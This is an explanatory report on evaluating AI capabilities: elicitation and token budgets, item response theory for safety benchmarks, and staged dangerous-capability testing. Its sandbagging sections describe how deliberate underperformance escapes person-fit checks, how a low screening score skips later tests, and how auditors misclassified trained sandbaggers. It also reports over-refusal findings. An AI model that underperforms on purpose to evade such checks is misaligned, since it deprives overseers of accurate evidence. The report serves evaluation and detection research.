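The size of the error depends on how fast success rises with tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study with the company Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate on hacking tasks by about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives a hypothetical model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. At that rate, about 5.4 points per doubling, the model would pass 20% at about 14 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would record a ceiling that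 the model could pass with a slightly larger budget.

More tokens don't always help. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares security agents on an offensive benchmark, Cybench, and a defensive one, BOTS v1. Success on Cybench rose with the token budget, but a larger budget brought no meaningful improvement on BOTS v1, and the best model there used fewer tokens than some weaker ones.

### The argument against upper bounds

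If more tokens can turn failures into successes, so can better tools, further training or a method nobody has thought of yet. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude from this that evaluations can't set an upper bound on a system's capabilities. Completing a task shows that a system can do it, but after a failure the tester has no principled way to tell whether a better attempt would bring out the ability. *What Lies Beyond Perception* reached a similar conclusion about systems that hide what they can do, but Barnett and Thiergart's argument also applies to a system that is trying its best.

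In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw, on the security benchmark CyberSecEval 2. Project Naptime then gave the same model a better scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work. With this scaffold, the model exploited 71% of the flaws with one attempt and 100% with several.

If the items are equally hard, going from 5% to 71% is a gain of 3.8 units on the Rasch scale, more than the 2.77 units between a 20% ceiling and an 80% floor. With better tools, items that had looked well beyond the model's ceiling were close to its floor.

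Barnett and Thiergart add that a model may learn a missing skill from its prompt during the task. If it narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task, a tester might conclude that it is far from completing the whole task, even though a few worked examples in the prompt could be enough for it to succeed.

No list of methods can be complete, but the GPT-4 Turbo result is weaker evidence for this than it first appears, because the original test made little use of tools and other evaluators found the ability within a few months. The result shows that a single failed attempt is poor evidence of a limit. A failure that persists after several teams have tried different prompts, tools and budgets is better evidence, though never proof.

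### Bounds with conditions attached

One reply is to make elicitation systematic. AISI's *Science of Evaluations* page lists a structured protocol for elicitation experiments, published in July 2025 to help calibrate risk assessments. McFadyen and colleagues used the same prompts, tools and methods for every model in their main experiment. A fixed procedure makes models comparable and lets other testers repeat the work, but it doesn't show that the tests brought out everything a model can do. McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge this. They chose simple methods on purpose and describe their results as a lower bound on what such methods can achieve.

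Another reply is to leave a safety margin by acting well before a test shows the dangerous capability itself. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework did this. Barnett and Thiergart also recommend conservative limits, but they doubt that anyone knows how large the margin should be. In the GPT-4 Turbo case, the new scaffold would have used up a margin of two or three Rasch units, which would seem generous to most testers.

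A ceiling is most useful when it includes the test conditions, as in "this model solves fewer than 20% of these items with 10 million tokens and these tools".

 

Such a bound can be enough when the worry is misuse. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle rule out a particular misuse if they are better than any likely attacker at getting the model to perform. Evaluators have some advantages, such as access to versions of the model without safety training and the ability to train it further for the task. They lose most of these advantages if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, and they may never match a well-funded government. The bound also goes out of date as tokens get cheaper and more attackers can afford a budget that once seemed unrealistic.

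A conditional bound is much less reassuring if the worry is that the system will act on its own, because it might use abilities that no evaluator managed to bring out. The evaluators' budget and tools would then no longer be the relevant limit.

### Looking past the first failures

An adaptive test can guard against uneven ability by trying a few levels above the apparent ceiling. Suppose the tester gives five items at the next level and continues if the model solves at least two. Qwen2.5-32B, which solved 56% of the L4 items, would pass this check 88% of the time. A model with a true success rate of 5% would pass about 2% of the time. Five extra items would therefore correct most of the early stops at L3.

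Testing one extra level wouldn't be enough if the gap were wider, so the tester can also spread a few items over all the remaining levels, including the hardest. If the model fails them all, the evidence at each level is weak, but a large recovery above the gap would probably have shown up.

When a bank mixes several skills, it is better to run a separate graded sequence for each, so that failing an item in one skill doesn't end testing of the others. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues tested leading models from 2024 and earlier on tasks adapted from an adult intelligence test. The models scored above the 98th percentile of people in verbal comprehension and working memory, but all except one scored below the first percentile in perceptual reasoning. Later models improved greatly, but they still did better on algebra problems written in words than on equivalent problems shown in pictures.

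Separate sequences require more items, because each needs enough for its own estimate. Four sequences of 30 items take 120 in all, though the tester can run them at the same time. Splitting the bank also leaves fewer items for calibrating each sequence. Splitting makes most sense when earlier models' results show that a model can be strong in one skill and weak in another, as with rotation and changes of viewpoint in the spatial test.

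### Raising the budget before accepting a failure

To avoid mistaking the token limit for the model's ceiling, the tester can start with a small budget and raise it only around the level where the model begins to fail, since easy items rarely need the extra tokens. In AISI's study with Irregular, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At those prices, running 14 items with that limit would cost about $140 and at most $840, which is affordable for the one or two levels that determine the ceiling.

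Rerunning only the failed items would bias the result upward, because the model gets a second chance at the items it failed and keeps credit for those it solved. A model that solves each item 12% of the time would solve 23% of them at least once in two independent attempts, which would put it above the 20% cut-off even if the larger budget didn't help. The tester can avoid this by continuing the interrupted runs, or by giving new items at the larger budget from the start.

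A long run also contains the results for every smaller budget. *Beyond Success Rate* uses this to compare budgets fairly, by checking what the agent in each completed run would have achieved under a lower limit. The comparison is valid as long as the agent would have worked the same way under that limit.

The budget is large enough when further increases no longer help. AISI is working on what it calls minimum informative budgets. It plans to find them by increasing the budget and checking whether the hardest tasks a model can solve stop getting harder. The increases have to be large. At 5.4 points per doubling, twice the tokens would make no visible difference in a sample of 14 items, while a tenfold increase would add about 18 points. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a curve can also level off because of a time limit or a cap on the number of steps, so the tester should check why the last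 runs ended.

If success is still rising at the largest token budget the tester can run, the tester has not found a ceiling and should report only a lower bound. If success has stopped rising, the tester can try a different prompt and a better scaffold at the same difficulty level before recording a ceiling, along with the budget, prompt and tools used. These steps don't help if a model fails on purpose, since it can do so however many tokens it is given.

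## Adaptive tests of safety behaviour and the detection of deliberate underperformance

A model that fails on purpose may be detectable because it fails items that a genuinely weaker model would pass. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, used IRT to look for such patterns. They first calibrated eight safety benchmarks on 192 language models, and this calibration also showed how short a safety test can be.

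The benchmarks contain 5,255 items, of which 5,067 remained after the researchers dropped unanswered items and those on which every model scored the same. Most are harmful requests, and a model usually passes by refusing. "Ability" here therefore means a tendency to behave safely. A model with high ability might be capable of helping with a weapon but decline to do so.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, distinguish such tendencies from capabilities and question whether ordinary IRT suits them. More skill at algebra never makes a model worse at algebra, but a model can be too cautious. OR-Bench-Hard, one of the eight benchmarks, tests for excessive caution with harmless requests that look harmful, and a model passes by answering them.

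### Three kinds of safety behaviour

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a separate ability for each model on each benchmark. They then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits that could explain why some results rise and fall together. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

They call the first factor refusal strictness. Models that refused more requests on HarmBench also refused more on SORRY-Bench (a correlation of 0.89), but they did worse on OR-Bench-Hard (−0.67 to −0.77), so the stricter models also refused harmless requests more often. The second factor, truthfulness, was almost unrelated to strictness. The third, contextual harm, links AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, with a benchmark of health questions.

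The factor names are only rough labels, since the truthfulness factor includes Do-Not-Answer, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. Some of the statistical criteria favoured two factors instead of three, but all of them ruled out a single "safety" ability.

An average of opposing behaviours is hard to estimate from a few items. The rank correlation between a 25-item adaptive test and the plain average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard was 0.79. It rose to 0.96 when the researchers reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score so that all three measured strictness. A single benchmark can have the same problem. Ai2, an American research institute, found that the harmful prompts in WildJailbreak mainly measure safety, while its harmless prompts are more closely related to general reasoning.

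### How few items are enough

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a fixed 25-item test for each factor and tried it on models they had left out of the calibration. The three tests use under 2% of the items. Their rank correlations with the full results were 0.94 for strictness (against 0.90 for random items), 0.83 for truthfulness (against 0.67) and 0.89 for contextual harm (against 0.87). Careful selection therefore helped a good deal with truthfulness but very little with contextual harm.

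Predicted scores were typically off by 0.04 to 0.07, or about four to seven percentage points if scores run from 0 to 1. The plain-language summary of *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* gives the error as about 5% of a standard deviation, but errors that small would give rank correlations above 0.99.

Adaptive tests needed even fewer items. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, about ten items gave rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 with the full benchmark, while using 97–99% fewer items. Score errors were 18–34% lower than with ten random items. This advantage shrank to 4–21% at 25 items, and at 50 items random selection predicted the score at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

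Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, a paper for the ICML conference, applied Fluid Benchmarking to six safety benchmarks. They looked for the number of adaptive items that gave a rank correlation of 0.90 with the full benchmark:

| Benchmark | Models | Items in full | Adaptive items for 0.90 | Correlation with as many random items |
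|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafety | 77 | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | not reached with 3,000 | 0.97 |

Random items did slightly better than adaptively chosen ones on HarmBench and much better on SafetyBench, where about 556 random items were enough. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest that adaptive tests work best when a few items discriminate far better than the rest, because the program can pick those first, and that it loses its advantage once they run out. SafetyBench doesn't fit this explanation, since its items vary widely in discrimination. The SafetyBench data covered only 29 models, ten of them held out, so poor calibration may be part of the reason.

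Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how unreliable calibration can be. They split their set of models into two halves, used one half to pick the 25 most discriminating items, and recalculated the discrimination of those items from the other half. The items kept 38% of their apparent discrimination on HarmBench and 28% on AdvBench. Calibrating with starting assumptions that penalise extreme values raised these figures to 76% and 68%.

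Safety benchmarks also have strong ceiling effects. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 models gave safe answers more than 95% of the time. Spagliardi and colleagues report that IRT still separates them, with abilities from 1.19 to 6.06. But IRT can't make up for the lack of hard items. A model that scores 99.9% has given only one unsafe answer in 1,000, and under the Rasch model, an ability estimate based on those 1,000 answers alone would have a standard error of more than 1.

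A short adaptive test can rank models by how strict they are, but a few safe answers in a row can't rule out an occasional dangerous one.

WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, so Spagliardi and colleagues count a wrong answer as safe. A model that knows the answers but hides them therefore gets the same score as one that doesn't know them.

### Answers that don't fit together

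Person-fit statistics measure how well one test-taker's answers agree with the IRT model. Examiners of people use them to look for cheating and careless answering. The best-known one, *l*_z, starts from the logarithm of the probability of all the answers, given the estimated ability:

L = sum of ln(P) for items passed + sum of ln(1 − P) for items failed

l_z = (L − expected L) / standard deviation of L

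A strongly negative value means that the answers are improbable for any model with that ability. Suppose a Rasch test has six items, with difficulties from −2.5 to 2.5 in steps of one. Three models each solve three items, so all three get an ability estimate of 0:

| Answers | *l*_z |
|---|---|
| Solves the three easiest items | 1.0 |
| Fails the easiest item, solves the next three | −1.3 |
| Solves only the three hardest items | −6.0 |

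To test this on language models, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 196 HarmBench items and told models to be as cautious as possible because they were being evaluated. The models were therefore pretending to be safer than they were, rather than less capable. Depending on the prompt, the instruction applied to every item (uniform), only to the kind of harm the model was worst at refusing (targeted), or only to items containing a certain phrase (triggered).

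The cut-off for *l*_z was −0.87, and 10% of ordinary models fell below it. The auditor needed no earlier results from the suspect model.

| Extra caution | Flagged by person-fit | Typical change in estimated ability |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 28 of 31 runs (90%) | 0.24 to 0.35 for targeted and triggered |
| Triggered | 29 of 30 (97%) | |
| Uniform | 11 of 31 (35%) | 1.69 |

Person-fit is less good at detecting uniform caution because a model that is stricter on everything looks like an ordinary model with higher ability. Detection also depended on the prompt's wording, with person-fit flagging about a fifth of the uniform runs under two of the three wordings and 70% under the third.

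A false-alarm rate of 10% is high if sandbagging is rare. Suppose one model in 100 sandbags selectively and the check catches 90% of such models. It will flag about 11 models in 100, and only about 8% of those flags will be correct. Honest models can also have uneven abilities. The models that failed the spatial test's L3 items and passed many at L4 could look suspicious if the calibration had placed L3 below L4 in difficulty. A flag is a reason to investigate a model, but it is weak evidence that the model is sandbagging.

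### Comparing a model with its own record

A sudden change in estimated ability can reveal underperformance that person-fit checks miss. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues gave models a new 40-item test, compared the result with an earlier ability estimate, and flagged any change too large to be due to chance on a test of that length. This caught 84% of the uniform runs. Combining it with the person-fit check caught 94–97% of runs of every kind.

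Using both checks also means more false alarms. If each wrongly flagged 10% of honest models, independently, together they would flag 19%. The comparison works only if the model was not sandbagging in the earlier test. A model that had always sandbagged would show no change, and an honest model would show one if its developer had made it more cautious.

The company serving the model may also have replaced it. To check for this, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared answers to 500 chosen items with stored answers, and correctly identified 13 of 14 models. The tester first has to know how often a model's results change when the same items are repeated. In the researchers' repeated runs, the median disagreement was 2.8% on Do-Not-Answer but 25% on TruthfulQA, whose automatic scoring is more sensitive to small differences in wording.

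### False failures in an adaptive test

In an adaptive test, a deliberate failure also changes which items come next. Suppose a model of ability 2 deliberately fails the first three items and then does its best. With the settings of the five-item example at the beginning, its estimated ability falls to −1.04, and the program gives it an item it has a 95% chance of solving. Five successes in a row bring the estimate back only to about zero, where it started.

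After 12 items, the estimate would average about 0.3, compared with about 1.4 if the model had tried throughout. The starting assumption keeps even the honest estimate below 2, and the three false failures lower the estimate by a further 1.1. If the test continued until the standard error fell to 0.3, the difference between the two estimates would shrink to about a quarter of a unit. Stopping after three consecutive failures would have ended the test before the model gave any honest answers.

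A short test also makes the false failures harder to notice, because the early answers look suspicious only once later ones have shown that the model is much stronger. After ten items, the ability estimate would be about 0.1, and a model with that ability would fail all three opening items about 5% of the time. Once the standard error had fallen to 0.3, the estimate would be about 1.6, and a model with that ability would honestly fail all three only one time in 570.

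The later items add little to a person-fit check. The program picks items that the model is about equally likely to pass or fail, so neither result is surprising. If every item had exactly even odds, every possible set of answers would be equally probable, and *l*_z would be zero divided by zero. More generally, *On the Performance of the lZ Person-Fit Statistic* reports that the statistic's power to detect unusual answers depends heavily on the test's difficulty.

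The cut-off of −0.87 can't be carried over to an adaptive test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used person-fit statistics only on fixed sets of items, where 100 items worked about as well as 196. Meijer and van Krimpen-Stoop (2006), in *Exploring new methods to detect person misfit in CAT*, explain that the usual statistics follow a different distribution in adaptive tests, and propose new ones. Another approach keeps a running sum of the differences between actual and expected results, so that a streak of unexpected failures stands out. In *CUSUM-based person-fit statistics for adaptive testing* (2001), these sums detected odd answers better than other statistics did.

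A tester can also add easy items after the adaptive part to check for deliberate underperformance. An honest model that solves each of 20 such items 95% of the time will fail four or more in only 1.6% of tests. A model that deliberately fails a third of its easy items on average will fail four or more in 94% of tests. Designers who remove easy items, as Li and colleagues did for ATLAS, lose the items most useful for this check.

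### Looking for other signs

Psychologists who suspect someone of faking memory loss sometimes look for scores below chance. A person who doesn't know the answers should do about as well as a random guesser, so a much lower score suggests that they know the answers and are avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) applied this test to three small language models, using ten-option questions in four subjects. Even when the models were told to underperform, none of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below the 10% expected by chance.

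Two of the models largely ignored the instruction. The third mostly chose the same two letters, whichever answer was correct. A tester could detect that by comparing how often the model picks each letter with how often it usually does. Person-fit statistics may be less useful here, because *l*_z is best at detecting random answers and less sensitive to repeated ones, according to *Reducing Calibration Bias for Person Fit Assessment by Mixture Model Expansion*.

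Asking a model whether it sandbags is unreliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 such questions to ordinary models, and Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed three times and Llama-3.1-8B six times.

### Models trained to underperform

The models in both prompting experiments were following an instruction, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that models trained to underperform may be harder to catch. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic studied such models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team trained some models to hide their abilities, and another team had to find them among ordinary models without knowing how any of the models had been trained.

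The second team spent up to 160 hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger because the model's mistakes looked like those of a weaker model, and such answers would probably also pass a person-fit check. The team also rated all three honest models as more than 90% likely to be sandbagging. One of them was a small model padded to look larger, so the team had expected too much of it.

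Probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, pointed to one of the sandbaggers but also reacted to harmless habits that the first team had added. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites later evidence that probes work differently from model to model and generalise poorly to other kinds of deception. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) describes adding small random changes to a model's weights and checking whether its scores improve, which they rarely should in an honest model. Taylor and colleagues tried a similar method after the game and got ambiguous results.

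Further training worked better. Fine-tuning a sandbagging model on a single correct solution to a task restored its full performance on that kind of task. With this method, the second team identified the sandbagger it had missed, but it still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because it ran out of time.

A better score after such training doesn't prove sandbagging, because honest models sometimes improved too, in one case by ten percentage points on science questions. One sandbagging model improved by about 35 points on hacking tasks, although it had been underperforming by only about 13. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this training to remove any sandbagging, even if they can't tell whether there was any. They caution that it may work less well on models that start sandbagging on their own than on models that researchers have trained to do so.

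## Staged testing for dangerous capabilities

The team that looked for sandbagging in five models spent up to 160 hours and still classified most of them wrongly. A trial of whether a model can help people build a weapon takes even longer. Developers can't do such work on every model, so they usually begin with quick automated tests. If the results look worrying, they go on to long agent tasks, human trials or red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model. This resembles multistage testing, except that each stage uses a different kind of test and a low enough score ends the process.

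*Benchmark Early and Red Team Often* (Barrett, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) suggests running public benchmarks often during development and calling in weapons and cyber experts for private tests when a model scores high. The benchmarks are cheap but less accurate, because they have to leave out sensitive details. The private tests can include those details but cost more. The paper also recommends checking how closely the two kinds of results agree, because the experts would never test a model that scores low on the benchmarks but could help an attacker.

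### From benchmarks to human trials

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry group, describes three kinds of assessment. For biological weapons, they might look like this:

| Assessment | What the testers do | Time or cost | What clears the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative capability | Compare its biology benchmark scores with an earlier model's | Days | It scores below a model already judged safe |
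| Bottleneck | Test whether it gives novices a skill that normally holds attackers back | A few days to two weeks | The obstacle remains |
| Threat simulation | Have novices attempt a safe version of the main steps, with and without the model | Too costly for every model | It adds little to their success |

Within the cheapest assessment, developers may run only part of a benchmark at first, then run the rest if the model comes close to a level of concern. The order of the assessments can also vary. For example, a developer might run a human trial early to find out whether its bottleneck tests measure the right skills.

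A bottleneck test depends on experts choosing the right bottleneck. A model that can't come up with new biological threats may still help an attacker in some other way. Attackers can also combine a model that is good at ideas with one that is good at details, even if each fails the test alone. Developers often use expert performance as the threshold for concern, which assumes that a novice who performs far below an expert poses little risk.

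Some models shouldn't go through the ordinary screen. A small model trained mainly on biological sequences may be dangerous despite low general scores, and a model with a new kind of ability may need expert review because existing benchmarks don't measure it.

The Frontier Model Forum says unexpectedly low scores may also justify further testing, since the setup may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose. In a staged process, a model that deliberately scores low on the initial screen avoids every later test.

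### How misses compound

Suppose two stages each catch 90% of dangerous models, and their mistakes are independent. The second stage tests only the models that the first one flagged, so together they catch 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. A third stage of the same quality would lower this to 73%. With two stages, even a perfect second stage would raise the total only to 90%, because it wouldn't test the dangerous models that the first stage missed.

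The combined figure is higher than 81% if the two stages tend to miss the same models, and it reaches 90% if they miss exactly the same ones. It falls to 80% if they never miss the same model.

Giving two tests at the same stage, and continuing to the next stage if either result is worrying, has the opposite effect. A dangerous model then goes undetected only if both tests miss it. If each test catches 90% of dangerous models and their errors are independent, both will miss only 1% of them. This also produces more false alarms, as with the paired checks for sandbagging. The second test adds nothing if both tests miss the same models, for example because the testers used the same poor prompt.

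The other way to miss fewer models is to set a low cut-off for the screen. Suppose the screening score differs from a model's true level by a random error with a standard deviation of one unit. A cut-off at the level of concern catches half the models at that level. Lowering it by 1.28 units catches 90% of them, and lowering it by 2.33 units catches 99%.

A lower cut-off on the screen sends more harmless models to the costly full evaluation. Suppose five models in 100 are dangerous, and the full evaluation catches 90% of the dangerous models that reach it. A screen that catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones sends 14 models to the full evaluation. With a lower cut-off, the screen might catch 99% and wrongly flag 30%, which sends 33 models on and raises the share of dangerous models caught by both stages from 81% to 89%. The developer pays for about 48 more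 full evaluations for each additional dangerous model caught.

At $3 million per evaluation, that comes to $144 million. If a missed model could cause $2 billion in damage, the lower cut-off is worthwhile when the chance of that damage exceeds about 7%. The Frontier Model Forum reaches the same conclusion qualitatively, noting that developers may deliberately include too many models because missing a dangerous one is worse than running an unnecessary test.

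### METR's screen for weaker models

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* shows what such a screen could look like in a developer's policy. It is a template for companies whose models are well behind the most capable ones. METR left the cut-off scores blank, and its *Published company policies* describes the draft as an illustration, not a recommendation.

The developer runs inexpensive benchmarks of general ability and of skills relevant to weapons, hacking and AI research, then runs the full evaluation if the model reaches the cut-off on any of them. METR advises setting the cut-offs for dangerous skills well below the scores of human experts and of leading models from early 2024. On BioLP-Bench, a test of biological laboratory protocols, the average expert scored 38%, OpenAI's o1 scored 33% and GPT-4o scored 20%, so a suitable cut-off would be well below 20%.

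This screen can clear only weak models. Frontier models would exceed the cut-offs at once and need the full evaluation anyway, so staging saves their developers much less work.

Under the template, a developer that has left the screening stage repeats the full evaluation at least every six months, and whenever a model uses at least four times as much effective compute as the last fully evaluated model. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as more computing power. Because the developer always compares against the last fully evaluated model, small increases can't add up unnoticed. Three successive increases of 50% bring effective compute to 3.4 times the original, and a fourth brings it to 5.1 times, which triggers a new evaluation.

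### METR's full suite for autonomous agents

In March 2024, METR published an example protocol for the expensive stage of testing, which checks whether a system could carry out harmful work on its own. METR wanted a small team to be able to complete it in about a month for a few million dollars. The tasks fall into seven levels, and tasks at each level take people four times as long as those at the level before.

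The tester runs tasks at every level, whatever the model did on the easier ones. The success rates, averaged within each level and then added up, give a total, L, which converts into a time horizon in hours:

H = 4^L / 60

Two of METR's hypothetical models show how much this single number can hide:

| Level | Human time | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–4 minutes | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 4–15 minutes | 94% | 70% |
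| 2 | 15–60 minutes | 80% | 60% |
| 3 | 1–4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 4–16 hours | 10% | 40% |
| 5 | 16–64 hours | 0% | 30% |
| 6 | 64–256 hours | 0% | 20% |
| Horizon | | 1.7 hours | 2.8 hours |

The two models' horizons differ by only about an hour, but Model B completes a fifth of the longest tasks and Model A completes none. A test that stopped at level 3, where both succeed half the time, would make Model B look weaker. When testing for dangerous capabilities, it is therefore safer to run the hardest level even if a model does poorly on the easier ones.

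METR considered a substantial risk of catastrophe unlikely from a model that scored below one hour, even if the developer then scaled it up fourfold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already reached an hour by METR's later method, which calculates horizons differently. The leading models of 2026 are far beyond an hour, so the threshold can no longer be used to show that such a risk is unlikely for them.

When a model crosses a conservative threshold, METR suggests that the developer will often do best to pause and build better tests before paying for expensive safeguards. METR acknowledges that a company under pressure to release its model could design the new tests to give the result it wants.

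### How to spread tests over levels of danger

A developer with a limited budget has to choose between tests near the current level of its models and tests for more severe dangers. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this choice mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They put dangers on one scale of severity and give each level a test sensitivity, r, the rate at which the available tests detect that a system can reach that level.

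The estimated danger is the highest level at which any test detects something. The model assumes that a system always fails tests above its true level, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. The chance that every test misses a system that has crossed a threshold is:

chance of a miss = exp(−∫ r(u) du), from the threshold to the system's true level

If r is 0.5 at every level, a system two units beyond the threshold goes undetected 37% of the time, and a system five units beyond it goes undetected 8% of the time.

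Bova and colleagues use examples on a scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5. The delay in the table is how far a system typically gets beyond the threshold before a test detects the crossing, excluding crossings that no test detects.

| Sensitivity up to level 6 | Sensitivity above level 6 | Chance of a miss by level 10 | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | under 0.01% | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 8% | 1.5 |
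| 2 | 0.1 | 9% | just under 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 41% | 1.3 |

Very sensitive tests that end just past the threshold miss about as many crossings as tests a quarter as sensitive that cover the whole scale. The average delay is shorter in the 41% case than in the 8% case, but only because many crossings that were detected late in the 8% case are missed in the 41% case.

If nearly all the effort goes above level 6, the tests detect almost every crossing eventually, but about one unit later than tests with the same sensitivity across the whole scale. They also give little warning that systems are approaching the threshold, so governments and developers have less time to prepare. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current frontier and tests for greater dangers.

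The numbers are only illustrative. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the sensitivity of real tests is hard to work out from published results, which mostly give pass rates. Their model also leaves out false alarms. But the estimate depends on the highest level detected, so it avoids the error that a discontinue rule caused in the spatial test. A failure at one level doesn't lower the estimate if the system succeeds at a higher one, provided someone runs the higher test.

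### AISI's graded hacking tests

AISI sorts its short hacking tasks into four tiers by the skill they require: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that no model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at that tier. That is just short of the 80% needed to put the model's floor at the expert level, and its ceiling lies above the top tier.

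AISI adapts the difficulty from one generation of models to the next, not within a single test. It began with questions in a chat, then added the short hacking tasks, and later built simulated networks called cyber ranges. This resembles a very slow staircase procedure in which the difficulty has only increased. AISI's published results for the two easier tiers go back to models from 2022, while those for the two harder tiers begin with models from August 2025.

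The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack from the discussion of token limits, is one of these ranges. AISI records how many steps a model completes and whether it reaches the end.

| Model | Complete attacks | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | – |
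| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |

If AISI had counted only complete attacks, Opus 4.6 would have scored zero, the same as a model that couldn't take the first step. The step count shows that it got halfway, which is a useful warning when better models are coming. The Frontier Model Forum mentions partial credit as a possible early signal for the same reason.

The average number of steps can mislead, though. Mythos Preview's three complete attacks account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps. Its other seven attempts averaged only about 18, not much more than Opus 4.6, so most of the improvement came from the complete attacks. The steps also may not be equally hard, so completing 16 of 32 doesn't mean that a model has half the ability it needs.

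Ten attempts per version are also too few to rule out luck. If both versions of Mythos Preview were equally likely to succeed, the later one would still get six or more of their nine total successes about 18% of the time. Results on the second range, Cooling Tower, are better evidence of improvement. The first version never completed it, while the later one completed it in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* concludes that a new version of the same model can change the estimate noticeably, so a developer can't assume that an early evaluation still holds for the version it releases.

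Cooling Tower also shows a weakness of long tasks whose steps depend on one another. The range is meant to test attacks on industrial equipment, but the first version of the model got stuck in the ordinary computer network it had to get through first, so its failure revealed little about its skill with industrial systems. Getting stuck kept it from reaching the later steps, much as a discontinue rule would. A tester could avoid this by starting some attempts partway through the task.

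These tests are nearly too easy to measure the most capable models. In AISI's set of short tasks, only six take experts eight hours or more, and the later version of Mythos Preview solved all six every time with only 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI keeps the token limit low because success rates would otherwise be too high to calculate a time horizon. The low limit makes sense for comparing models, but it understates what an attacker with a larger token budget could do, so decisions about safeguards should use the results from the larger budgets.

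Success on the ranges is also limited evidence, because the model starts with access to the network, nobody defends it, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems, but does not conclude that it could attack well-defended ones. AISI plans to add active defences, which would make the ranges harder and more realistic.

### Crossing a threshold and ruling it out

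Staged tests are supposed to lead to a decision. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with published safety policies. These policies typically connect capability thresholds to safeguards. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, argue that a threshold should be convenient to measure, correspond to a real threat, and be clear enough for experts to agree whether a result exceeds it. They want developers to settle any disagreement about the threshold before the test.

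In one of their examples, the threshold is a 10% success rate at a damaging network attack. A model that succeeds 15% of the time would exceed this threshold but still count as failing reliably under the 20% standard for a capability ceiling. Attackers can often try again, and at 10% per attempt, 22 independent attempts give them a 90% chance of at least one success. The ceiling for dangerous tasks therefore has to use a much lower success rate than the ceiling for ordinary ones.

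Enough successes on a realistic task can show that a model has crossed a threshold. Showing that it hasn't is harder, because a failure may only reflect poor elicitation. METR's template calls for tasks that any system with the dangerous capability should be able to do, along with evidence that the model can't do them even after a serious elicitation effort, which may include further training and the best available tools. Even this evidence goes out of date, because people find better prompts and tools after a model's release.

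Sampling error makes ruling out a capability harder still. Under the 2024 protocol, a tester who wants to be 95% confident that a model is below a threshold repeats the tasks until the whole confidence interval lies below it, with a correction for checking repeatedly. A tester who can't show this treats the model as above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is a 10% success rate. Without the correction, showing that a model is below it typically takes about 100 runs if the model succeeds 5% of the time, and about 2,400 if it succeeds 9% of the time. When a model is that close to the threshold, it will usually be more practical to assume that the model has crossed it.

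A developer can also act before the evidence is conclusive. Under METR's template, the developer adds safeguards unless there is reasonably strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and halts development and deployment as needed until the safeguards are in place. Suppose a developer can't rule out that an unreleased model has crossed the threshold for hacking. This rule would require the extra safeguards even though the developer hasn't found that the model is dangerous.

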